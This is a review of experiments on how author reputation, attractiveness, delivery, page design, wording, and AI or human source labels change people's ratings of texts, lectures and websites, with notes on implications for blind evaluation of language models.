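Ulsperger and colleagues suspected that the flood experience mentioned in the second experiment had served as a kind of expertise and hidden the effect of an academic career. In the third experiment they varied academic and personal expertise separately. Academic expertise raised credibility by about half a point, while first-hand experience of a major flood and practical work on prevention had no significant effect. This weakens their explanation, because if personal experience adds nothing to credibility, it is hard to see how mentioning it could have hidden the academic effect. That effect may be small enough that a study of about 200 people sometimes fails to detect it.

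### Missed errors and misplaced confidence

Unlike these experiments, the one by Chen, Ren and Guo had an independent standard for what the rating should have been, because the researchers planted errors in the texts. They gave 180 Chinese language students twelve short English texts with Chinese translations. Three experts had unanimously agreed that each translation contained three segments with errors and three acceptable ones. A label attributed the translation to a senior professional translator or to an undergraduate translation student, or indicated that no information was available. The researchers rotated the labels so that every translation appeared equally often under each.

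On a seven-point scale, the professional label raised quality ratings by 0.284 compared with no information, and the student label lowered them by 0.218. Both effects are modest, but the labels also changed how participants edited the text. The odds of failing to fix a real error were 1.62 times as high under the professional label as under the anonymous one, and the odds of needlessly changing an acceptable segment were 1.75 times as high under the student label.

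The professional label also helped by reducing the odds of a needless change to 0.68 times the anonymous level. If participants with no information about the translator mishandled 30% of the faulty segments and 30% of the acceptable ones, the odds ratios imply that participants who saw the professional label would mishandle about 41% and 23%. The label makes people more reluctant to intervene, which is harmful in a text with many errors and helpful in one with few. Half of the test segments had errors, probably a much higher share than in a real professional's work.

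Participants also rated their confidence in each decision. On average, they were about 75% confident and 69% accurate. The researchers measured overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. Compared with the anonymous condition, overconfidence was about 7.5 percentage points higher for faulty segments under the professional label, and about 6 points higher for acceptable segments under the student label.

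Overconfidence defined in this way rises whenever accuracy falls, even if people feel no surer than before, and the labels did reduce accuracy on those segments. So the experiment shows that participants' confidence did not fall to match their accuracy when a label misled them, but it does not show that the labels made them feel more certain. For the same reason, it can't establish that overconfidence caused the missed errors, and Chen, Ren and Guo do not claim that it did.

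### Is it a mistake to rely on a name?

Chen, Ren and Guo do not call their participants irrational. Professionals usually make fewer errors than students, and nobody had told the participants that the labels were arbitrary. The reviewers of the finance paper can be defended in the same way if Nobel laureates tend to write better papers than beginners.

In the example of papers that deserve 7 or 5 on average, suppose that a reviewer's impression of a paper is a 6 and is as noisy as the blind scores were. The reviewer's best estimate for the same text is then 6.5 if the author is famous and 5.5 if not. The defence therefore justifies a gap of one point, but a gap of three points would be a mistake.

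The anonymous condition does not show whether reviewers gave the author's name too much weight. A reviewer who sees no name presumably imagines a typical author, so a sensible reviewer would rate the paper highest under Smith's name, lowest under Inoua's and somewhere between with no name, as would a prejudiced one. The anonymous verdict is not necessarily correct either, since 48% of reviewers rejected the nameless paper and 52% did not, and nothing in the experiment shows which of them were right.

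To apply the lens model's test for bias, researchers would need ratings of many papers by famous and unknown authors, with the authors' names hidden, to show how well fame predicts quality. Huber and colleagues used only one manuscript, so they could measure how much weight reviewers gave to fame but not how much it deserved. The famous name cut rejections from 65% to 23%, an effect that would be fully justified only if fame predicted quality very well or reviewers were very unsure of their own reading.

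Past success is also a suspect measure of how good an author is. If reviewers have favoured famous people for decades, then some of those people's publications and citations result from their fame. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1968 as the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little.

Adjusting a score for the author's reputation can cause trouble when several people do it, even if the adjustment is reasonable. If two reviewers raise their scores because the author is famous, and the editor then makes a further allowance for the name, the reputation is counted more than once. If the reviewers do not know the name, they judge only the text, and the editor can take the author's record into account once or not at all.

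Hiding authors' names from reviewers does not always change the outcome much. In a trial at the *American Economic Review* from 1987 to 1989, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way, while those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. Anonymity can also fail, since software can identify the author of an unsigned paper 40% to 50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for very prolific authors. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain. The web search conference adopted double-blind review in 2018, after its own experiment.

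## Experiments on attractive authors, attractive pages and impressive wording

A writer's Nobel Prize may be some evidence of a paper's quality, but the writer's face is much weaker evidence. If a photograph of the writer changes a rating, it is hard to argue that the rater had a good reason for the change.

### Essays with a photograph of the writer

In 1974 the psychologists David Landy and Harold Sigall had 60 male students rate either a well-written or a poorly written essay from 1 to 9. A third of the students saw a photograph of an attractive woman who had supposedly written the essay, a third saw one of an unattractive woman, and the rest saw no photograph.

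| Photograph | Well-written essay | Poorly written essay |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive woman | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| None | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Unattractive woman | 5.9 | 2.7 |

Compared with no photograph, the attractive face raised the good essay's rating by 0.1 points and the poor essay's by 0.5. The unattractive face lowered them by 0.7 and 2.0 points, so most of the effect was a penalty for unattractiveness. The exact sizes are uncertain because each average comes from only about ten students.

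Two follow-up experiments in 1978 suggested that the effect was narrower than it had seemed. Male judges again rated an attractive woman as more talented than an unattractive one. Female judges rated the attractive woman slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. When the supposed writer was a man, his looks did not seem to affect the ratings.

Research on employment has produced different results. *The effects of physical attractiveness on job-related outcomes*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), found that looks mattered as much for men as for women and that professionals were as biased as students. It also found that the bias had weakened over time. But an employer is choosing a person to work with, and may care about looks in a way that someone marking an essay does not.

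The attractiveness stereotype also affects judgments of some qualities much more than others. A meta-analysis by Eagly and colleagues (1991) found a moderate average effect, which was largest for social competence, intermediate for intellectual competence, and near zero for integrity and concern for others. A good-looking author's essay might therefore seem cleverer but not more honest.

Later studies of faces do find an effect on trust. *Pretty Privilege*, by Scholz, Jeftic and Du, describes a study with data from 45 countries in which people rated attractive faces as more intelligent and more trustworthy. That result is a correlation, but the paper also describes an experiment in which the same people received higher ratings on both traits with a beauty filter than without one. Participants in studies like these have little information besides a face. A rater who also has the author's text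 may rely on the face less, and Eagly and colleagues found that the strength of the stereotype varied with whether participants had other information about the person.

The effect can spread from one person to another. Rougier, De Houwer and colleagues (2023), in *From Halo to Conditioning and Back Again*, repeatedly showed people an average-looking face beside another face. When the other face was attractive, people gave the average-looking person higher ratings on qualities other than looks. The size of the change depended partly on which traits people believed go together, so a vague pleasant feeling probably doesn't fully explain it.

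### Warm and cold lecturers

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, asked whether liking someone changes even judgements of things that people can see and hear for themselves. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a marked accent. In one version he was friendly and respectful towards students. In the other he was cold, and explained that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

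Students liked the lecturer much more when he was warm (5.5 on an eight-point scale) than when he was cold (3.2). Most who saw the warm version also found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half liked his accent in the warm version, and hardly anyone did in the cold one. The reported test statistics imply that ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent differed between the versions by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations.

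The lecturer might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms about the same in each. With so few students, this check could easily have missed a moderate difference, and without sound it could not test whether he softened his accent.

*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports an experiment that varied only what students heard about a lecturer. Students who expected him to be warm rated him as more effective as a teacher, more humorous and less irritable than students who expected him to be cold. Whether they thought he was a professor of social psychology or of physical education made no difference.

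The Michigan students may not have been mistaken. They were rating how appealing or irritating they would find each feature, and an accent may be more grating when the speaker is disagreeable. Their account of their own judgement is harder to defend. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less.

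When the experimenters pressed them afterwards, most students still denied any influence, some of them heatedly. One insisted that she had judged his appearance before he spoke and "stuck with it". The denials are understandable, because each student had seen only one version and could not know how they would have rated the other. The influence shows up only in a comparison of the two groups. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that institutions deciding on rules such as blind review should not rely on people's assurances that they can judge independently.

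FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published research, has no entry for this experiment or for Landy and Sigall's. The catalogue is incomplete, since it also omits the 1978 follow-ups, but the two experiments are famous despite their small samples of students.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1970 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to a group of medical educators. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the mathematics of human behaviour. They had based the talk on a popular article on game theory and filled it with invented terms, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. They later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups of professionals. All three groups, 55 people in total, rated it favourably. In 1973 the researchers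 concluded that Fox had seduced his audiences into an illusion of having learned something.

The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the reputation, the jokes or the jargon won the audience over. David Walker also notes in a commentary on the study that nobody asked the audience whether they had understood the lecture. Over 90% said it had stimulated their thinking, which may well be true. A contributor to the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists other questions from the form, and an entertaining actor could deserve a yes to some of them, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and whether he presented it in an interesting way.

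*Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016) reviews Ware and Reed Williams's controlled follow-up experiments, along with later work. In the first experiment, 207 students each watched one of six lectures by the same actor. His delivery was either lively or flat, and he covered many, some or few of the relevant points. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. Their test scores depended on the content. Their ratings did too when the delivery was flat, but when it was lively, they rated a lecture that covered few points as highly as one that covered many.

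Students also learned more from the lively lectures, so delivery was a somewhat valid cue to learning. A 1982 meta-analysis of 12 such studies found that delivery had a large effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the reverse was true of content. If the ratings were supposed to measure learning, students gave delivery too much weight. An expressive lecturer can cause learning by holding people's attention, but a warm tone has no effect on whether a sentence is true.

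The evidence is mixed on whether the halo spreads to specific scores. In a 1979 experiment by Meier and Feldhusen, lively delivery raised every score on the form, including those unrelated to enthusiasm. But in 1982 Marsh and Ware reanalysed the early experiments, separating the overall rating into five qualities, and found that delivery mainly affected the score for enthusiasm, while content affected the score for the lecturer's knowledge.

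Higher stakes have not reliably protected raters from these cues either. Marsh and Ware found that only content mattered to students who expected money for correct test answers. But in a 1979 experiment by Perry, Abrami and Leventhal, the Dr. Fox effect appeared in only one of four groups, the one whose members could earn extra course credit but had not studied the accompanying texts. The elaboration likelihood model can explain why these motivated but ill-informed students relied on delivery, though it has more trouble explaining why unmotivated students did not.

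Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students, and Fox again got high ratings. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that the ratings were still high when the researchers left out the introduction presenting Fox as a world expert, and when they warned students against automatically agreeing with questionnaire statements. Students who knew some game theory recognised that the talk was meaningless but still found the speaker engaging.

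Peer and Babad also asked students whether they had learned anything, a question missing from the original form. Most students in every group said no, and Peer and Babad concluded that Fox had entertained them without fooling them. Strømsø points out that about 30% thought they had learned something. That is a high false positive rate for a lecture written to be nonsense, although it is far below what the favourable ratings suggested. FORRT classes the replication as mixed.

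### Attractive screens and websites

Designers have found a similar pattern with objects. In 1995 Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed 252 people 26 layouts for the screen of a cash machine, and asked how beautiful each was and how easy it looked to use. The two ratings correlated at 0.59. The ease-of-use ratings were much less closely related to the features that designers thought would make a layout easy to use in practice. Noam Tractinsky repeated the study in Israel, expecting a weaker link between beauty and apparent ease of use, but found a stronger one.

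These participants had only looked at the screens. In *What is beautiful is usable* (2000), Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar had 132 students do tasks on a simulated cash machine. For some students, the machine was slow and its buttons did not always respond. After using it, students still rated the attractive versions as easier to use, and the faults made no detectable difference to that rating. Researchers call this the aesthetic-usability effect.

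The effect of looks on perceived usability has not always replicated. In 2012 Tuch and colleagues had 80 people use an online shop that was either attractive or ugly and either easy or difficult to use. The shop's looks did not change how usable people found it, but those who had struggled with it thought it less beautiful afterwards. The results may differ because serious problems in finding a product are harder to overlook than a slow button. If so, looks would matter most when the alternatives work about equally well.

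Fogg and colleagues (2003) studied credibility, which is closer to what raters of text are asked to judge. More than 2,600 people each compared two live websites on the same kind of subject, chose the more credible one and commented on why. About 46% of the comments mentioned how the site looked, and about 14% mentioned whether its information was accurate. In a companion study, specialists in health and finance mentioned looks much less often.

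Those percentages show what people talked about, which may differ from what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's students were wrong about the causes of their own ratings, and Fogg's participants may have been too. Some may have mentioned the design because it was easy to describe, and others may have been swayed by it without saying so. The researchers also didn't vary the design while holding the content fixed, so the sites that looked professional may also have had better information.

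### Legible statements and needlessly long words

How a sentence looks can influence whether people believe it. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. This fits the processing fluency account.

Later experiments found limits to the effect. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found that a legible statement seemed truer when it followed statements that were hard to read. If everything on a page is equally clear, clarity may not make any one claim seem much truer. After Christian Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the legible ones were usually false, they began to judge legible statements as less true, so feedback can change what readers infer from ease of reading.

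Another well-known fluency experiment, from 2007, suggested that people solve trick questions better when the print is hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty makes them think more carefully. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. This is a reason not to assume that awkward formatting would make raters more careful. It does not refute Reber and Schwarz, who measured belief rather than problem-solving.

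Difficult vocabulary can make readers think less of a writer. For a 2006 paper, Daniel Oppenheimer took personal statements by applicants to graduate school and replaced ordinary words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The 71 Stanford students who read them were less willing to admit applicants whose statements had the longer words. Synonyms chosen this way often fit badly, so Oppenheimer also simplified a difficult dissertation abstract. Readers thought its author was more intelligent when they read the simplified version. Readers also preferred the simpler of two translations of Descartes.

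Readers also thought an author less intelligent when the typeface was hard to read. When the text was faint because the printer was obviously low on toner, they rated the author as more intelligent. People can apparently discount a difficulty when they see that the writer did not cause it, but they sometimes discount it too much.

### Difficult prose, equations and neuroscience

Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He took the closing sections of four management papers and rewrote them to be easier, and in two cases also harder, while trying to keep the content the same. He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which is meant to approximate the years of schooling a reader needs:

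$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \times (\text{average words per sentence} + \text{percentage of words with three or more syllables})$$

A text with 15-word sentences and 10% long words scores 10, and one with 25-word sentences and 15% long words scores 16. The originals scored 14 to 17, the easy versions 8 to 10 and the hard versions about 21. Armstrong asked 32 management academics to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. They gave the easy versions significantly lower ratings.

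Armstrong read this as modest support for the idea that academics admire what they can't understand. But both hard versions scored slightly below their originals, by 0.3 and 0.2 points, so making the prose harder did not raise ratings further. The easy versions were far simpler than anything in the easiest management journals, and the academics may just have preferred prose that sounded like a journal. Much of the gap also came from a single paper, which scored 4.6 in its original version and 2.9 in its easy one.

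His other evidence was that, across ten management journals, those that were harder to read had more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. But prestigious journals may just publish work on harder subjects.

Adding technical material to a text affects ratings more consistently than making its prose difficult. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation unrelated to the study. The abstract with the equation got the higher rating from 62% of readers in the humanities and social sciences and 46% of those in mathematics, science and technology. If the equation had made no difference, about half of each group would have preferred it.

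Weisberg and colleagues (2008) ran a similar test with irrelevant neuroscience. They wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added remark about brain activity that explained nothing. The remark made explanations more satisfying to novices and to students on a neuroscience course, especially when the explanations were bad. It did not raise experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) and Weisberg's group later replicated the effect in non-experts.

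McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that printing a brain scan beside an article made its reasoning seem sounder. But Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found that the picture had little or no effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues likewise found that images added nothing to the influence of neuroscience text, which, unlike a picture of a brain, at least looks like part of the explanation.

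### When simplicity helps and when complexity does

So easy sentences seem truer and plain writers seem cleverer, but equations and brain talk also impress people. Much of the conflict disappears once two kinds of complexity are separated. Consider the advice that cooked lentils keep for about four days in the fridge. A writer could make it harder to read without adding anything:

> Refrigerated leguminous preparations retain their suitability for consumption for approximately ninety-six hours.

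Or the writer could leave the easy sentence alone and add something technical:

> Cooked lentils keep for about four days in the fridge, because their water activity is above 0.95.

Water activity measures how much of a food's water is available to microbes, and moist food does spoil sooner, but the figure does not explain why lentils keep for four days and not two. The first version resembles Oppenheimer's inflated essays, which readers disliked, while the second resembles Eriksson's equation and Weisberg's neuroscience. A reader can skim the technical part, follow the rest, and assume that the writer knows something they do not. A chatbot's answer can likewise combine short, clear sentences with technical decoration and benefit from both.

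The question raters are asked also matters. Reber and Schwarz asked whether a statement was true, while Eriksson asked about the quality of research and Armstrong about its competence. Readers may reasonably expect competent research to be hard to follow in places, but they have no such reason to expect a true statement about where a city is to be hard to read.

The rating also depends on what readers blame for the difficulty. It falls if they blame the writer, as they probably did with the thesaurus essays, but may rise if they blame the subject or their own ignorance. Armstrong expected it to rise when a message comes from a respectable source in the reader's own field, because readers who have spent time on something they can't follow will want to believe that it was worth reading. He did not test the effect of the source, since none of his passages named an author or a journal. An experiment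 could test it by presenting the same difficult text under a professor's name and under a student's.

Knowledge of the subject reduces the appeal of technical additions. Readers with a mathematical background did not favour Eriksson's equation, and Weisberg's neuroscience did not impress experts, presumably because they could tell it was irrelevant. A little training was not enough, since Weisberg's students were still impressed after several months of a neuroscience course. Armstrong's academics were also experienced, with over 87% having refereed for journals, but they read only a concluding section, which gave them little to check.

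## Experiments that label text as written by AI, a person or an expert

Researchers can vary whether readers think a person wrote a machine-generated text by showing them a source label, a statement about who or what wrote it. An AI label could lower or raise the text's rating. The tendency to prefer a person's work or advice to a machine's is called algorithm aversion, and the opposite tendency is called algorithm appreciation.

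### Separating the label from the writing

If a person's article gets a higher rating than a chatbot's, and both carry correct labels, readers may have preferred the person's writing or merely disliked the AI label. To find out which, researchers can cross the true origin of a text with its label. Some readers see the person's article with a human label and others see it with an AI label, and the same goes for the chatbot's article. Imagine that the average ratings out of 7 are:

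| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Written by a chatbot | 5.6 | 5.2 |

With correct labels, the person's article scores 5.4 and the chatbot's scores 5.2. But the chatbot's article scores 0.2 points higher when both have the same label, and the human label adds 0.4 points to either article. An experiment with only correct labels would have wrongly suggested that the person wrote the better article.

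Write W for the advantage of the human writing and L for the advantage of the human label. The person's text leads by W + L when the labels are correct and by W − L when they are swapped, so

$$W = \frac{\text{correct lead} + \text{swapped lead}}{2} \qquad L = \frac{\text{correct lead} - \text{swapped lead}}{2}$$

This assumes that the label has the same effect on both texts, which researchers can check from the four averages.

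*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that experiments often put different labels on items that are all human-made. This measures the effect of the label but not of the true source.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, compared hidden, correct and swapped labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between a human-written text and one from GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. The table shows how often they chose the human-written text.

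| Task | Labels hidden | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

According to the formulas, being labeled as human gave a text an advantage of 16 to 19 percentage points relative to an even split, while being written by a human gave it a disadvantage of 2 to 8 points. For news summaries, correct labels reversed the result, with the AI versions winning 55% of the comparisons when the labels were hidden and 39% when they were shown.

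These effects may be so large partly because the task made it easy to rely on the labels. The workers saw both labels side by side and earned 42 to 60 cents a task, and the texts often gave them little reason to prefer one over the other. A worker in a hurry could choose the text labeled as human-written without reading closely.

### When an AI label lowers ratings

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found a much smaller effect when people rated items one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true, and rated on a scale from 1 to 6 either how accurate each was or how likely they were to share it. Each story had an original headline and one ChatGPT wrote from the article.

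An AI label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points. The same label lowered the ratings of human-written headlines by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group. Labelling false headlines as false lowered their ratings more, by 0.56 points.

Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, cancelling nearly all of that advantage. Half of the headlines in each version were true, so the label was unrelated to whether a headline was true. Under the lens model, any effect of the label on accuracy ratings was therefore bias, though participants had no way of knowing that. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

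The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers took the label to mean. Some learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style. Others learned that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label did not significantly change ratings in either group. It lowered ratings when people learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and it lowered them by about the same amount when people got no explanation. People seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no person was involved, and to rate the text lower for that reason.

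In Cao and Zhou's experiment with translation students, translations averaged 13.67 out of 15 when labeled as human and 12.35 when labeled as AI. With the human label, 73% of scores were 13 or more, compared with 42% with the AI label. Each translation carried each label for half of the students, so a difference in quality between the translations cannot explain the gap. But the experiment used only one translation by a person and one by GPT-4, and every student worked on both in the same session, which encouraged them to compare the two.

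### When an AI label does little

König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks. The researchers told 383 of them, in a note below the text, that ChatGPT had written it, and gave the other 391 no source. The two groups differed by at most 0.14 standard deviations on every measure, including trustworthiness, interest and willingness to follow the advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

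Most readers missed the note, and only 135 of the 383 could later name AI as the source. If the note affected only those 135, a difference of 0.14 across the whole group would mean a difference of about 0.4 among them. That is an upper estimate, since 0.14 was the largest difference and could be due to chance. König and colleagues still found no significant effect on trust when they accounted for who had noticed the source. However, the readers who noticed it had more education and knew more about nutrition, so they might have rated the text differently anyway. The experiment shows that a note below a text has little effect on average, but it is weaker evidence about readers who know that they are reading AI text.

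*Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of actual and stated author. Its 366 readers in eleven countries, most of whom had at least a master's degree, read a blog post about food research. Either a researcher or GPT-4 had written the post, and a statement attributed it, correctly or not, to researchers or to AI. Attributing human-written posts to AI had no significant effect on how readers rated their quality. GPT-4's posts scored about 5% to 6% lower than human-written ones when both were attributed to researchers, and attributing the posts to AI seemed to remove that disadvantage. The last two results are weak because each version had only about 90 readers and the results were significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis.

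Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers value disclosure because it removes doubt about who wrote the post. But the AI statement also said that the authors had reviewed and edited the content and took full responsibility for it. Altay and Gilardi found no penalty when people believed that a journalist had stayed involved, so the assurance of human review may explain the result just as well.

Averages can also hide opposing reactions. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an AI label had almost no average effect on ratings of short stories. Yet readers thought the same story had taken much less time to write when it carried the label, and those who thought a story had taken longer enjoyed it more. Readers with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend the labelled stories, while the label had little or no negative effect on those with positive attitudes.

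Research on news is similarly mixed. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a review of 47 studies, found 28 with a clear enough result on whether AI authorship affects credibility. Five found a negative effect, six a positive one, eight no effect and nine a mixed or conditional one. For trust, four of 15 studies found a negative effect and none a positive one. These counts weight small and large studies equally, and they don't distinguish between no effect and an effect that a study was too small to detect. The disagreement is older than ChatGPT. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* describes inconsistent findings on earlier automated news, and a meta-analysis in which any differences were fairly small.

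### Research abstracts with hidden and disclosed origins

Readers may value a mixture of human and machine work more than either alone. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with training in computing or statistics read abstracts of machine-learning papers. Most of them had or were pursuing a doctorate. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by a small Llama model, and one the model wrote from the rest of the paper. About half of the readers knew the true origin of each abstract, and the others had to guess.

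Readers guessed the origin correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce with three options. They recognised only three of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts. They showed no significant preference among the three versions when the origins were hidden, but 55% chose the AI-edited version when the origins were disclosed.

Trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, showed a similar pattern. When readers were told how the abstracts were produced, AI-edited abstracts averaged 0.83, human ones 0.78 and fully AI-written ones 0.54. When they were not told, AI-edited abstracts averaged 0.28, human ones 0.38 and fully AI-written ones 0.51. Readers may have liked the idea of combining a researcher's knowledge with AI editing.

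Akpinar and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that disclosure itself builds trust. Their tests compare each average with the neutral midpoint, which does not establish that disclosure raised the average. The readers without labels also had to work out who wrote each abstract, and their comments suggest that they looked for clumsy phrases and other signs of AI. This extra task might have lowered their ratings even if labels have no effect on trust. Because the labels were always true, the experiment also cannot show whether an "AI-edited" label would have made the other versions more popular too.

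### Specialist machines and chatbots with a doctor's title

A label can also present a machine as a specialist. In a 1996 experiment by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Glenn Leshner, people watched the same news and entertainment clips either on one general-purpose television or on two sets, one labelled for news and the other for entertainment. They rated the clips more favourably on the specialist sets, although the labels had no bearing on the clips' quality. A label that describes a chatbot as a medical or legal specialist can be informative if its developer trained it for that work.

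Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, use the term "synthetic authority" for the credibility gained by impersonating a real clinician or inventing one. Some evidence suggests that such a cue would improve ratings of text. König and colleagues cite an experiment on vaccination information in which an expert label led to better evaluations than an AI label or no source.

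In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people talked to Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A web page, Drew itself or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry then corrected the error. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. The doctor's title therefore gave Dr. Kerry no detectable advantage, though with groups of 40 the study could easily have missed a modest one.

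Participants who met both chatbots rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.6 out of 7 and Drew's at 4.7. The difference could come from the title or from accuracy, because Dr. Kerry had been right and Drew had been wrong. When Drew corrected its own mistake, its expertise rating was 5.5, nearly as high as Dr. Kerry's. To isolate the title's effect, Sen and Lee would have needed another group in which a second chatbot with a plain name made the same correction.

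Sen and Lee gave both chatbots human names and gender-neutral avatars. They did not vary how attractive the avatars were, so their results do not show whether an attractive avatar would raise ratings the way an attractive photograph of a writer sometimes does.

### Model and company names

The name of a model or company is also a source label, and it may affect ratings through the maker's reputation. Few studies seem to have tested this directly with human raters. Two experiments used language models as judges, and people may react differently.

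In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's texts under true, false or no labels. The labels could change the verdicts a great deal. For example, Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions and favoured answers from their own model. Showing them the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8%. The bias must have come mostly from the answers themselves, perhaps from a familiar style or format, so hiding the names would not have removed it.

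### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the label was more noticeable in some experiments than in others. Altay and Gilardi describe an earlier experiment in which an AI label on headlines lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both AI and human labels. In the other studies, the effects were similarly large when Zhu's workers saw both labels side by side and when Cao and Zhou's students saw both in one session, but small when König's and Keenan's readers each saw a single text. Pairwise votes are side-by-side comparisons, so labels may influence them more than they influence separate scores.

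Readers' assumptions about unlabelled text also matter. Altay and Gilardi think that people assume an unlabelled headline was written by a human, but Akpinar's readers suspected some AI involvement in every kind of abstract. If readers already suspect AI, a label gives them little new information. Similarly, a basic AI disclosure did not change what the 2,610 participants in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) thought of an AI system. Labels warning that the system was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users, lowered several ratings by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

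Differences in topic do not explain the results well. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people resisted algorithms more in subjective tasks. But the AI label had almost no average effect for fiction, which is highly subjective, and it lowered accuracy ratings for factual headlines. The news review found that effects sometimes differed between genres, such as finance and sport, but only nine of its 47 studies tested conditions of this kind.

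Stakes do not explain the differences in label effects either. Nutrition advice matters more to most readers than a practice translation about Chinese festivals, but the label had a much larger effect on ratings of the translation. This is weak evidence because the two studies differ in many other ways. A better test would vary the stakes while keeping the text and label the same.

The publication dates of these studies don't support the idea that labels matter less now because people have become used to AI. Cao and Zhou's large effect and König's small one were both published in 2026. Publication dates also don't always reflect when data were collected. Keenan's 2026 article, for example, reports a survey from October 2023 to March 2024, about the same period as Altay and Gilardi's experiments. To measure a change over time, researchers would need to repeat one experiment with the same texts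 and labels.

Readers who can judge the content should need the label less, but the results are inconsistent. Keenan's well-educated readers mostly ignored it, while Cao and Zhou's trainees did not. In an older study that Altay and Gilardi describe, Dutch journalists rated news articles higher when they were labelled as written by a person, whereas other Dutch readers tended to prefer those labelled as computer-written. The journalists may have been defending their profession. Knowledge can also make readers more likely to notice a label, as it did among König's readers, and a label can influence only readers who notice it.

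### Hiding or revealing the source in evaluations

An evaluation that compares writing quality should hide the source of each text from raters. In Zhu's experiment, correct labels raised the share of votes for human-written Wikipedia introductions from 48.8% to 64.8%, a shift of about 114 points on the chess-style scale used for model rankings. A company name may have a much smaller effect, but even a small effect could reorder models that are nearly tied. An AI label on both answers should matter less, because its effects would largely cancel out. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote.

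Developers or publishers who want to know how readers will respond to a text that must carry a label in real use should show the label in the test, with the exact wording and placement they plan to use. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that the labels "AI-generated" and "edited with AI" could produce different ratings for the same text.

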